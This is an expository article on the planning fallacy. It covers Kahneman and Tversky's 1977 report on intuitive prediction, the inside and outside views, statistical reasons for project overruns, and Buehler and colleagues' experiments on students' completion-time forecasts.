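# The planning fallacy and Kahneman and Tversky's corrections for intuitive prediction

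## Two kinds of evidence for a forecast

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, or what it will cost, despite knowing that similar projects overran. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) named it in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American military. Only about two pages of the report cover the planning fallacy. The rest deals with the wider problem that experts often have to forecast by judgment, and their judgment errs in systematic ways. Kahneman and Tversky proposed two corrections, one for an expert's best guess and one for the range the expert puts around it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recounts that the British government decided in 2004 to use a method derived from their ideas when appraising large transport projects.

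### The report and its setting

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the work under its Advanced Decision Technology Program, which was meant to bring better decision-making methods into the Department of Defense. The report came out in June 1977 from Decision Research, an institute in Eugene, Oregon, that Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had founded in 1976. Copies went to the Central Intelligence Agency, the Naval War College and dozens of other offices. Flyvbjerg dates the text to 1979 because it appeared that year in *Forecasting*, a volume that Spyros Makridakis and Steven Wheelwright edited. *Intuitive prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) reprints it with small changes of wording as a chapter of *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a collection that Kahneman and Tversky edited with Slovic.

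The procedures take the form of a conversation between an expert, who knows a subject such as publishing or the repair of power stations, and an analyst, who knows how judgment tends to fail. The analyst asks questions that lead the expert to use what he knows and avoid the usual mistakes. Experts may also act as their own analysts.

Kahneman had recently tried something similar for Israel's foreign minister during peace negotiations with Egypt, an exercise described in Lanir and Kahneman (2006), *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*. Graduate students whom Kahneman had trained interviewed 19 people, for three hours on average, about the probabilities of 22 events, including all-out war with Syria, under different outcomes of the talks. When shown how much a failure of the talks would raise the chance of that war, the ministry's director-general remarked, "10 percent increase?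 That is a small difference." Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis, which lays out a choice as a gamble with explicit probabilities and values. The trouble in that exercise lay with the people who received the probabilities, whereas the 1977 report is about the people who supply them.

### Singular and distributional information

Kahneman and Tversky distinguish two types of information a forecaster may have. Singular information is evidence about the particular case. Distributional information, which they also call base-rate data, is knowledge of how outcomes were distributed in similar cases. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the singular information is what the forecaster knows about the author, style and plot, and the distributional information is what he knows about the sales of novels in general. In a forecast of a patient's survival, the singular information includes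 age, state of health and medical history, and the distributional information is the statistics for the relevant population.

Some problems offer almost no distributional information. The report's examples are the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia, for which the expert has only singular information. Kahneman and Tversky argue that when distributional information does exist, people give it too little weight, even when what they know about the particular case is scanty and unreliable.

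The evidence for this came mostly from Kahneman and Tversky's own earlier experiments. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they gave 114 psychology graduate students a short personality sketch of "Tom W.", who liked order and neat systems and had little feel for other people. The sketch was supposedly based on projective tests he took in high school. The students ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely Tom was to be in each. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had estimated that about 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The psychology students relied on the sketch even though they had a low opinion of such evidence. Their median estimate was that predictions from projective tests would name the right field 23% of the time.

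A second experiment allows an exact comparison with the right answer. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that a set of 100 personality descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that it covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and gave, for each, the probability that the man was an engineer. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes how far apart the two groups should be. In terms of odds it reads

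O = Q × R

where Q is the odds before reading the description (30 to 70 for one group, 70 to 30 for the other), R measures how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer, and O is the resulting odds. Both groups read the same descriptions, so R is the same for both and cancels out. The second group's odds should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4 times, those of the first. Where the first group answered 50%, the second should have answered about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

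When the subjects knew nothing about the man they were judging, they gave the right answers, 30% in one group and 70% in the other. But when they read a description written to be useless ("a man of high ability and high motivation", well liked by colleagues), the median answer was 50% in both groups. They had replaced good distributional information with worthless singular information.

How far this applies to project forecasts is less certain. People have stereotypes of engineers and lawyers, and a description can resemble one or the other. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to give more weight to base rates when the outcomes are points on a scale, with no stereotypes attached. Completion times and costs are such outcomes, so the claim that planners neglect base rates needs separate evidence.

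### Why distributional information is not a prior

In the engineer experiment, the odds Q are both a base rate and a prior, which is the probability one holds before a given piece of evidence comes in. Kahneman and Tversky say that distributional information is not the same as a Bayesian prior, because the first is defined by its content and the second by the order in which things were learned.

A forecaster's prior does not always include distributional information. A doctor who has examined a patient, for example, may form an opinion about how long he will live from singular information alone. That opinion is her prior for whatever she learns next. If she then looks up the survival figures for the disease, the distributional information arrives as new evidence. The order would make no difference to a perfect Bayesian, who would reach the same answer either way. The distinction between singular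 and distributional information matters for real forecasters because they tend to underweight the distributional kind, and they may do so whether it reaches them early or late. An expert can have a firm prior that includes no base rate, and the analyst's job is then to add one.

### The inside view and the outside view

Each type of information has a corresponding approach to forecasting. In what the 1977 report calls the internal approach, the forecaster focuses on the parts of the problem, namely the steps in the plan and the difficulties that might arise. In the external approach, the forecaster treats the problem as one of many and does not try to foresee the particular way the plan might fail. For a project, Kahneman and Tversky phrase the external question as "how long do such projects usually last?"

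The current terms are the inside view and the outside view. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman says that he and Tversky adopted these labels later, and he traces the distinction to an embarrassing experience of his own. In the 1970s he had assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a draft would take to finish, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and that the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later, but nobody ever used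 it.

The story is useful because Fox had both types of information all along. A few minutes earlier he had written down an estimate in line with everyone else's, and he did not connect the other teams' history with his own team's future until somebody asked. The story is weak evidence that the outside view works, because it is a single case that Kahneman chose to tell for how it turned out, and he himself calls the forecast's accuracy a fluke. His argument for the outside view is more general. He holds that a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies. This gives what he calls a baseline prediction, the one a person would make knowing only the category to which the case belongs. Details of the case are then used to adjust it. For example, to guess the height of a woman in New York, one starts from the average for women in the city and raises the guess on hearing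 that her son plays center for his high school basketball team.

Kahneman and Tversky believed that anything that makes a problem look unique encourages the inside view, including deep involvement in the case and detailed knowledge of it. This is a problem for anyone who hires experts, because people hire them for that involvement and knowledge. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) later traced over-optimistic forecasts in organizations to the same tendency to see each problem as unique.

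According to LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, a web forum entry, people have since broadened the meaning of "outside view" beyond estimates from a class of similar past cases. The original, narrower sense has the advantage that one can check whether somebody has looked at how similar cases came out.

### The statistics behind the corrections

A distribution is a set of outcomes and how often each occurs. Suppose a publisher's last ten novels sold 1,000, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,000, 2,500, 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 17,000 copies. The average, the total divided by ten, is 4,000. The median, the value with half the cases on either side, is 2,250. The one bestseller pulls the average so far above the median that only two of the ten books sold more than the average. The same happens with costs and delays, where a few disasters raise the average much more than the median.

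A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kahneman and Tversky measure predictability by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, written ρ (rho). If ρ is 1, a higher prediction always goes with a proportionately higher outcome. If ρ is 0, the books the publisher liked sold no better on average than those he disliked.

A confidence interval, as the report uses the term, is a range that the forecaster believes will contain the true value with a stated probability. One publisher thinks there is one chance in 100 that a textbook will sell fewer than 3,000 copies, and one in 100 that it will sell more than 25,000. His 98% confidence interval therefore runs from 3,000 to 25,000. A colleague who gives 5,000 to 15,000 for the same book is claiming to know more about its prospects. (In ordinary statistics the phrase usually means a range computed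 from a sample. Here it expresses a belief.)

Regression toward the mean is the least intuitive of these ideas, and much of the report depends on it. Firms that did exceptionally well last year will on average do somewhat less well this year, and firms that did badly will on average do better, even if nothing has happened to either group. This is because an exceptional result usually owes something to luck as well as merit, and the luck does not carry over. If a class sits two tests with the same average and spread of scores, and the correlation between them is 0.5, students who scored 20 points above average on the first test will average about 10 points above it on the second. Likewise, the students who did best on the second test were, as a group, closer to the average on the first.

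In forecasting, an impression of a case is like a first test score. If impressions predicted outcomes perfectly, a forecast could be as extreme as the impression. If they predicted nothing, the best guess for every case would be the average for its class, however much the forecaster liked the manuscript. When impressions are partly predictive, the forecast should fall between the impression and the average, and the less predictive they are, the closer it should be to the average.

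### Three premises and a warning

Kahneman and Tversky base their approach on three beliefs about forecasting. First, most forecasts contain some intuition that cannot be removed. Even with a mathematical model, somebody has to choose the variables, the weights and the starting values. Second, the intuitions of knowledgeable people contain much useful information. Third, these intuitions are often biased in a predictable direction. Forecasters should therefore correct an expert's forecast rather than accept it as it stands or discard it. The outside view was not meant to replace the expert, and both corrections start from the expert's own judgment or from an estimate of how good that judgment is.

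Kahneman and Tversky give the most support for their claim about predictable bias. They cite studies in which stockbrokers, electrical engineers, intelligence analysts and physicians showed the same biases as laymen. They also compare a mistaken intuition to a visual illusion, which still looks right after one learns that it is wrong. If the comparison is right, warning experts about their biases will not help much, and they need a procedure to follow.

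Kahneman and Tversky argue much less for the claim that expert intuition is informative, though their correction depends on it. If ρ is zero, the expert's intuition adds nothing to the forecast. The 1975 exercise in Israel offers a small reason for caution. Lanir and Kahneman compared the answers of professional analysts with access to secret intelligence, academic specialists, and well-informed officials who did not work on the issue, and were surprised to find no systematic differences. With 19 respondents and no test of accuracy, this proves little, but it suggests that extra expertise adds less than one would expect on some complex political questions.

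Kahneman and Tversky wrote in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that some experience with their correction procedures indicated that they were feasible. But they warned that the procedures "have not been subjected to systematic evaluation" and should be taken as suggestions for better practice. Later accounts have sometimes omitted this warning. Flyvbjerg writes that experiments by Kahneman and others have shown the outside-view method to be more accurate than conventional forecasting, and lists *Intuitive Prediction* among his references for the claim. The paper contains no such experiment. It gives evidence that unaided forecasts are biased and a statistical argument for correcting them in a particular way, but in 1977 nobody had systematically tested whether the corrections improved experts' forecasts.

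## What the planning fallacy is and what it is not

### Three definitions

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the planning fallacy through examples, observing that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier schedules. They blamed this on the neglect of distributional information, which is information about how similar cases turned out. They accepted that wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but held, without citing a study, that the error is common even where people are penalized for underestimating. On this 1977 account, a late project is an instance of the planning fallacy only if the planner had relevant past cases to draw on and gave them too little weight.

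Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, define it instead as a state of mind in which someone is confident that his own project will go to plan while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects have run late. Their example is an academic who carries home a full briefcase on Friday, meaning to finish everything in it, though he knows he has never got past the first job or two on any previous weekend.

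In 2003 Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo greatly broadened the term. Flyvbjerg reports that they used it for the tendency to underestimate the costs, completion times and risks of planned actions and to overestimate their benefits.

These definitions classify some cases differently. Suppose a transport agency builds a railway on time and on budget, but only half the expected passengers turn up. The agency overestimated the benefits, so the 2003 definition covers this case, while the two older ones do not. Or suppose a first-time novelist with no idea how long novels take allows a year and needs three. She underestimated the time, which is enough for the 2003 definition, but she had no past cases to neglect and did not know that most novels run late. Finally, a builder whose last ten kitchens all ran late might be sure that the eleventh will finish on schedule, and it does.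 Buehler and colleagues' wording fits him because it concerns what he believed and knew beforehand, but he has not underestimated anything.

The evidence needed to establish the planning fallacy depends on how it is defined. In the 2003 sense, a record of forecasts and outcomes is enough. The narrower senses also require evidence of what the forecasters knew about earlier projects. *Backward planning*, a journal article on making time estimates more realistic, distinguishes the two by using "underestimation bias" for the simple tendency to guess too low. Buehler's definition, in a short piece for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), requires both the error and the knowledge of earlier projects. This definition requires the most evidence, and it describes the most puzzling behavior, since the people making the error already have the information that would correct it.

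### Many small obstacles

Kahneman and Tversky argue that the inside view tends to produce forecasts that are too low, and not merely inaccurate ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. A plan finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong. A building, for example, needs prompt deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather.
2. Each of these obstacles is unlikely, but there are many of them, so the chance that at least one will occur may be substantial.
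3. Intuition does not combine many small chances properly.
4. Planners who add an allowance for slippage usually add too little. The planned date acts as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust, but not far enough.

Suppose there are ten independent obstacles, each with a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60, so the chance of meeting at least one is

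1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A planner who looks at the obstacles one by one can reasonably dismiss each of them, and still has a 40% chance of being late.

However, with a 40% chance of delay, the project will probably still finish on time. It would take 14 such obstacles to make a delay more likely than not. The argument therefore shows that a plan is riskier than it looks, but whether most projects run late depends on how many obstacles they face and how likely those are.

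The average delay does not depend on the obstacles being independent. If a recession tends to bring strikes and late deliveries together, the chance of meeting at least one obstacle falls below 40%, but the average number of obstacles is still 10 × 0.05, or half an obstacle per project. If each one adds three months, the average delay is six weeks either way. When obstacles tend to occur together, fewer projects are delayed, but their delays are longer on average.

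The premise that any obstacle makes a project late is more questionable, since it holds only for a plan without slack. If the schedule has room for one obstacle, the project is late only when two or more occur, which has about a 9% chance of happening. In theory, a modest allowance therefore removes most of the risk of delay, so the argument depends heavily on its last premise, that the allowances people actually make are too small.

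### The curriculum team

The Israeli textbook project shows how small those allowances can be. When Kahneman asked for estimates, the team already had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. In his reconstruction, people extrapolated from how long the first two chapters had taken and how many remained, and the more cautious probably added a few months. Even so, the longest estimate was 30 months, well under half of the seven years taken by the fastest team that Seymour Fox, the group's curriculum expert, knew of.

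Kahneman thinks the extrapolation failed partly because the first chapters were easier and the team's commitment was then at its peak. It failed mostly because of divorces, illnesses, and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies, which nobody had anticipated. These slowed the writing and caused long periods when almost nothing happened. Before the book was finished, Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the ministry had lost interest.

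Fox's figures were worse than "seven to ten years" suggests, because about 40% of the teams he knew had never finished. For a date to have an even chance of being met, 50 of every 100 teams must have finished by then, which is five-sixths of the 60 that ever finish. If the finishing times were spread evenly between seven and ten years, that date would be nine and a half years away. The team finished sooner than that, in eight years.

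This famous case fits the definitions imperfectly. Fox knew the history of other teams when he wrote down his estimate, but Kahneman does not suggest that Fox's colleagues knew how badly such projects usually went. After Fox told them, they still carried on. In Kahneman's words, "we gave up rationality rather than the enterprise." A better forecasting method would not have solved this problem, because the team failed to act on the forecast it had.

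Kahneman and Tversky cited a 1970 study by J. B. Kidd as research on the bias in planning. Buehler and colleagues report that professional engineers in the study consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls in power stations would take. They also caution that teams of technicians carried out the repairs, and that the engineers' forecasts were group judgments, which are often more extreme than those of individuals. The study therefore shows that professionals make the error in real work, but it is weaker evidence about how one person forecasts his own task. It also only partly meets the narrower definitions of the planning fallacy, because consistent underestimation does not by itself establish what the engineers believed about earlier overhauls.

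Estimates also do not seem to improve as the work approaches. In *The Use of Subjective Probability Estimates in Assessing Project Completion Times*, Kidd and Morgan (1969) found little evidence that estimates for maintenance work became more accurate in the period before it started. King and Wilson had earlier reached the same conclusion about new construction. The maintenance estimates changed more often than the construction ones, perhaps because planners can specify a new building more clearly in advance.

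### Errors that resemble it

Optimism bias is the concept closest to the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, defines it as being overly optimistic about the outcome of planned actions. He lists it separately from the planning fallacy "writ large", by which he means roughly the 2003 definition, but it is hard to see much difference between the two. The narrower definition of Buehler and colleagues does separate them, because it combines optimism about the current project with pessimism about projects in general, whereas a thoroughgoing optimist would expect other people's projects to finish on time too.

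In Flyvbjerg's list, overconfidence is excessive confidence in one's own answers. In a numerical forecast, overconfidence makes the range too narrow, whereas the planning fallacy makes the central estimate too optimistic. A forecast can have either error or both. Someone who says "two years, but it could easily be nine" may have guessed too low without being overconfident, and a forecaster who is right on average may still give ranges that are far too narrow.

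The planning fallacy is an error in predicting how long a task will take, so it differs from procrastination, which is delay in doing the task. Brunnermeier's slides, *The Planning Fallacy* (2008), use the name for both underestimating how long tasks take and leaving most of the effort to the end. The 1977 report describes only the underestimation. A student who predicts that she will write her essay the night before it is due, and does so, has procrastinated but forecast correctly. Buehler's article for the SPSP notes that conscientious people often finish well before procrastinators, but both groups typically underestimate how long they will take. Starting late may explain why a task took so long, but people who know their own habits could allow for the delay in their predictions.

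Strategic misrepresentation differs from the planning fallacy because the forecaster does not believe the forecast. Flyvbjerg defines it as the tendency to deliberately and systematically distort or misstate information for strategic purposes, such as getting a project funded. He quotes a transport consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built."

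Flyvbjerg and Kahneman debated this publicly. In *Delusions of Success*, a comment first printed in 2003, Flyvbjerg (2013) praised Lovallo and Kahneman's account of over-optimism but objected that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. He thought their analysis held mainly where political pressure was slight. Lovallo and Kahneman replied that he had dismissed optimism because overruns had persisted for so long, which assumed that experts learn from their own and others' mistakes. They doubted that assumption. Kahneman later asked to meet people exposed to political pressure, and Flyvbjerg arranged an interview with senior officials at a planning association for the New York region. By Flyvbjerg's account, he and Kahneman came to agree that both optimism and deliberate distortion bias forecasts, and that distortion matters more as the stakes and the pressure rise.

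That is plausible, but we cannot tell from overruns alone how much each cause contributes. Strategic misrepresentation predicts systematic underestimates of cost, which is why Flyvbjerg argues that it fits the data, but sincere optimism predicts them too. The anecdotes and interviews are more informative because they concern what forecasters privately thought.

### Overruns without bias

Overruns can also arise when every forecaster is honest and well informed. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data and models made forecasts inaccurate, the errors would average about zero. They do not, so he concludes that the forecasts are biased. This conclusion is premature, because it depends on which number the forecaster was reporting.

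If the plan for the project with ten obstacles takes 12 months and each obstacle that occurs adds three, the most likely duration is exactly 12 months, which happens 60% of the time. The average is 13.5 months. A forecaster who gives the most likely duration has made no mistake, yet over many such projects the average overrun is 12.5%, and no project finishes early.

The effect can be much larger when outcomes are spread more smoothly. Suppose durations follow a lognormal curve, a common skewed shape in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Let the median be 12 months and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, be 0.5. The most likely duration is 12 × e^(−σ²), or 9.3 months, and the average is 12 × e^(σ²/2), or 13.6 months. The table shows how three forecasters would fare if each knew this curve perfectly but reported a different point on it.

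| Number reported | Forecast | Projects that run late | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely duration | 9.3 months | 69% | 45% |
| Median | 12 months | 50% | 13% |
| Average | 13.6 months | 40% | none |

So a record in which two-thirds of projects run late does not prove that anyone judged badly. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said that 68% of their past projects had finished later than they expected, almost exactly the share in the top row. When the estimates themselves are sound, the problem is how they are communicated. A finance ministry that adds up a hundred "most likely" costs and treats the total as what it will probably spend will run short.

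Selecting projects by their estimated cost can produce overruns even when the errors in the estimates are symmetrical. Suppose five proposed projects would each cost $100 million, and the estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest estimate will be about $77 million on average. If a government always funds the project with the lowest estimate, it will pay about $23 million more than estimated on average, an overrun of 30%. With ten proposals, the lowest estimate averages about $69 million, so the overrun is larger. The rejected estimates are too high on average, but nobody finds out because those projects are never built.

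This is regression toward the mean again, because estimates picked for being low tend to be low partly by luck. If the proposals really differ in cost, a low estimate will partly reflect a lower true cost, and the effect will be smaller.

Famous overruns are also a biased sample. Buehler and colleagues mention the Sydney Opera House, which planners expected to cost $7 million. It opened ten years late, in a scaled-down form, and cost $102 million. People tell that story because the overrun was so extreme, which makes it a poor guide to the size of a typical overrun.

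Flyvbjerg also argues that forecasts would have improved over the decades if technical error were the problem. This is a reasonable argument against blaming bad data and models, but a much weaker one against blaming skewness and selection, which will produce overruns for as long as forecasters report the most likely value and funders pick the lowest forecast.

### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest way to check whether skewness explains missed dates is to ask forecasters for a date and their probability of meeting it. However skewed the distribution is, they should meet half of the dates they give a 50% chance and 90% of the dates they give a 90% chance. If they persistently meet fewer, that would point to an error in judgment.

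Testing whether selection explains the errors requires a complete set of forecasts, including those for unfunded projects. If selection is the whole explanation, the errors across all the proposals will average out to zero. Funders rarely learn what a rejected project would have cost, so a useful substitute is work that has to happen whatever the forecast. Power-station overhauls are probably of this kind, which makes Kidd's result harder to explain by selection than an overrun on a railway that won funding in a competition.

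One could detect strategic misrepresentation by comparing a person's public forecast with one the same person gives in private when rewarded for accuracy. A strategic forecaster will give a later date in private, while a sincere one will give much the same date. Penalties are less useful for distinguishing the two than Kahneman and Tversky's remark about them suggests, because a contractor may accept a fine for lateness as the price of winning the work.

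If people neglect distributional information, their private forecasts should be too early even for projects that nobody selected, and should move later when someone asks them to recall similar cases and apply them. Fox changed his mind in this way, but he was only one person, and a proper test needs many forecasters and a comparison group that isn't asked to recall similar cases.

Some evidence counts against skewness and selection as complete explanations. Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would submit a thesis if everything went as poorly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date. The students were estimating something close to the worst case, so a preference for reporting the most likely value cannot explain the result. Selection cannot explain it either, because the researchers had not picked the students for their low estimates.

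There is also evidence that the planning fallacy is not universal. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article on the Project Management Institute's website, compares two sets of project records. One set shows little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration, and its small time overruns hardly vary with project size. The article also reports that how clients select contractors and procure work affects performance. If the fallacy came only from how people think, it should appear in both sets, unless the way the projects with little or no fallacy were planned or run had limited it.

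## Experiments on why people underestimate their own completion times

In four of their five 1994 studies, Buehler and colleagues recorded psychology students' predictions of when they would finish tasks, then waited to see when they finished. In the fifth, other students predicted when some of the earlier subjects would finish. The results leave little doubt that the students' predictions for themselves were too early, but it is less clear why, or what would make the predictions more accurate.

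### How large the error was

In the first study, 37 students in the last semester of an honors thesis course said by telephone when they expected to submit, and the course coordinator recorded when they did. In the second, 104 students described school projects and other tasks, such as cleaning an apartment, that they meant to finish within a week. The third study used school projects that students planned to finish within two weeks, and the fourth used a computer tutorial that took about an hour. For the fourth study, the table includes only students who made predictions without any prompting about the past.

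| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Correlation of predicted and actual days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% | 0.77 |
| School project, second study | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% | 0.36 |
| Other task, second study | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% | 0.48 |
| School project, third study | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% | 0.81 |
| Computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 0.60 |

The average delays are understated because they exclude work that was unfinished when the researchers stopped checking. The excluded work was four of the theses, still unfinished two semesters after the survey, and 22 of the 175 tasks in the second study.

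The students were far too confident of meeting their predicted dates, so skewed durations cannot explain these results. In the second study, they were 74% certain, on average, of finishing their school projects by the predicted time, but only 37% of the projects were finished by then. In the third, they were 84% certain, and 44% finished on time.

The forecasts were biased but also informative, since students who predicted later dates generally finished later. This gives some support to Kahneman and Tversky's premise that intuitive forecasts are worth correcting rather than discarding, at least when people forecast their own work. However, part of the correlation between predictions and completion times comes from deadlines. In the third study, the due date correlated 0.87 with the predictions and 0.91 with the actual completion times, so predictions and outcomes would have been correlated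 even if the students had known little beyond their deadlines.

The second study suggests that people may underestimate how much deadlines affect when they finish. For the 62 students whose school projects had deadlines, the work was due in 12.9 days on average. They predicted they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Their completion times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions only weakly (0.23). In the third study, students wrote down the deadline before predicting, and their predictions followed it much more closely. Their average error was also only about a day, but the tasks were different, so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to the order of the questions.

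### What people think about when they predict

To test Kahneman and Tversky's claim that planners neglect distributional information, Buehler and colleagues asked the students in the third study to say every thought aloud as they decided on a completion date. Two assistants sorted the recorded remarks into categories. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were plans for the project, 15% concerned the deadline, and 3% concerned problems that might arise. Only 7% concerned the student's own past projects, and most of those were about successes.

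These records are good evidence of what was on the students' minds, but weaker evidence of what influenced them. The students' predictions closely followed their deadlines, yet only a small share of their remarks were about deadlines, so something can have a strong influence without being mentioned often. Students who met their predictions were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past, but so few students mentioned it that this was a poor test.

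People who do remember being late may explain it away. An academic who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from her in-laws can expect to finish this weekend because they are not coming. Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain one occasion when they had finished later than expected and one when a friend had. Judges rated the causes students gave for their own lateness as more temporary than those they gave for the friend's (4.7 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and more specific to that project (4.2 against 3.6).

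The students may have been right. They chose which occasions to describe and may have chosen unusual ones. The fourth study avoided this problem by asking everyone to explain how the same tutorial had gone. As before, those who finished late gave more temporary and specific reasons than those who finished on time. But people with steadier lives may finish on time more often, in which case they would be right to give steadier causes.

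### Recalling past tasks and applying them

If the trouble is that people overlook their past, reminding them of it should help. The fourth study tested this with 123 students, who had either one or two weeks to complete the tutorial. The computer recorded when they finished, without their knowledge. Buehler and colleagues assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group predicted when they would finish, and answered questions about past assignments only afterwards.
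- The recall group first estimated how many days before or after the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The researchers then asked them to keep this in mind while predicting.
- The linking group did the same and answered two more questions. They worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they left their usual margin before the deadline, and they described a plausible way, based on past experience, in which they might end up finishing then.

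| | Control | Recall | Linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average error (days too early) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average size of error, early or late (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling past completion times did not by itself make a significant difference to predictions. The students who did only this had just reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, yet they predicted they would finish this assignment much earlier than that. When students also linked their past experience to the current assignment, their average prediction was a day and a half later than the control group's, a difference of about half a standard deviation, and the bias disappeared.

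This result is not clear support for the outside view, because the students in the linking group do not seem to have forecast from their past outcomes. Their usual margins did not correlate significantly with their predictions, and only one in eight mentioned past experience when listing their thoughts. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have persuaded students that something would probably go wrong, or led them to add a correction without much insight. They concede that imagining a slower path to completion might have had the same effect without any reference to the past. No group did only that, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of considering the past.

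Relying on the past would have made the forecasts worse. Students said that they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline. With that margin, they would have finished the tutorial in about 5.7 days given a one-week deadline and 12.7 days given two weeks, but they actually averaged 4.3 and 9.1 days. Predictions based on their remembered record would therefore have been about 1.4 and 3.6 days too late on average, whereas the students' own predictions, across all three groups, were 0.4 and 1.2 days too early. Buehler and colleagues do not know why students finished the tutorial so much faster than the assignments they remembered. Perhaps an hour's work for a psychology experiment is too unlike ordinary coursework.

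### Less bias without better accuracy

The linking group's predictions were right on average, but individually they were no more accurate than the control group's. Suppose, for example, that four tasks each take seven days. A forecaster who predicts five days for every task is two days too early on average. Another who predicts five days for two of the tasks and nine for the other two has an average error of zero, but also misses by two days every time.

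The relation is exact if one squares the errors:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The variance measures how widely the errors are scattered around their average. Removing the bias eliminates the first term on the right, so it makes forecasts more accurate by this measure as long as the scatter does not grow. Adding the same number of days to every prediction would leave the scatter unchanged. Buehler and colleagues infer that the linking exercise instead made some students too pessimistic, and that they balanced those who were still too optimistic.

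The thesis students' worst-case dates show the same pattern. They were about two weeks later than the students' best guesses, which cut the average error from 21.6 days to 6.9 when early and late errors offset each other. Regardless of direction, the average error was 23.2 days, against 22.6 for the best guesses. Many best guesses had been within five or ten days of the truth, while a few had been far too early, so moving every date later made the very early guesses more accurate but made many of the close ones less accurate.

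How much individual errors matter depends on how the forecast is used. A department staffing a hundred theses can tolerate large individual errors, because they will mostly cancel out if the forecasts are unbiased. A student who has accepted a job starting in June needs to know when she will finish her own thesis. Removing the bias may still help her if finishing late is much worse than finishing early, because she will be less likely to finish later than predicted. But she still won't know whether she is one of the students who need to allow more time.

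### Actors and observers

People seem less surprised by other people's delays than by their own. The fifth study tested this by having 123 new students, the observers, predict when the 41 students in the tutorial's control group, the actors, would finish. Each actor had three observers, who all knew the actor's deadline and prediction. One observer also saw the thoughts the actor had written down while predicting, another saw the actor's account of past completion times, and the third saw both.

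The actors had predicted on average that the tutorial would take 5.5 days, and the observers had predicted 8.5. It actually took 6.8, so the actors underestimated by 1.3 days and the observers overestimated by 1.7. The observers were no more accurate than the actors. The average size of their error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the actors, a difference that could be due to chance.

Observers did pay more attention to the past. Nearly half of them mentioned the actor's history, compared with 2% of the actors. But this explains only a small part of the gap between observers' and actors' predictions, because most of the gap remained when observers had no record of past performance. Observers who saw the actor's thoughts and nothing about past performance predicted 8.0 days, while those who saw only the past record predicted 8.8.

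A better explanation may be that the actors were working out how to get the tutorial done, while the observers were deciding whether to believe someone else's prediction. Of the observers who saw only the actor's thoughts, 59% mentioned problems that might arise, compared with 10% of actors. If this explanation is right, showing observers the actor's prediction may have encouraged their skepticism, and we do not know what they would have said without it.

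The observers' error was partly due to the particular task. They relied partly on the actors' remembered habits, and the actors finished this assignment unusually early by those standards. If the actors had kept their usual margin and finished after about nine days, the observers would have been nearly right, though slightly optimistic. Buehler and colleagues therefore do not expect observers to be too pessimistic in general.

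### Do people misremember how long things took?

A rival explanation is that people consult their past but remember it wrongly. Someone who remembers a three-hour job as taking two hours will allow two hours for the next one, and thinking carefully about his experience won't correct the error. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005), in *The broad applicability of memory bias*, defend this account against criticism from Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler.

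The best evidence for the memory account is that memory and prediction err in the same way. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. The memory account explains why people allow too much time for short tasks, which a theory that they ignore past overruns does not explain by itself. However, the same pattern could arise if people are unsure and guess toward the middle of the range in both cases.

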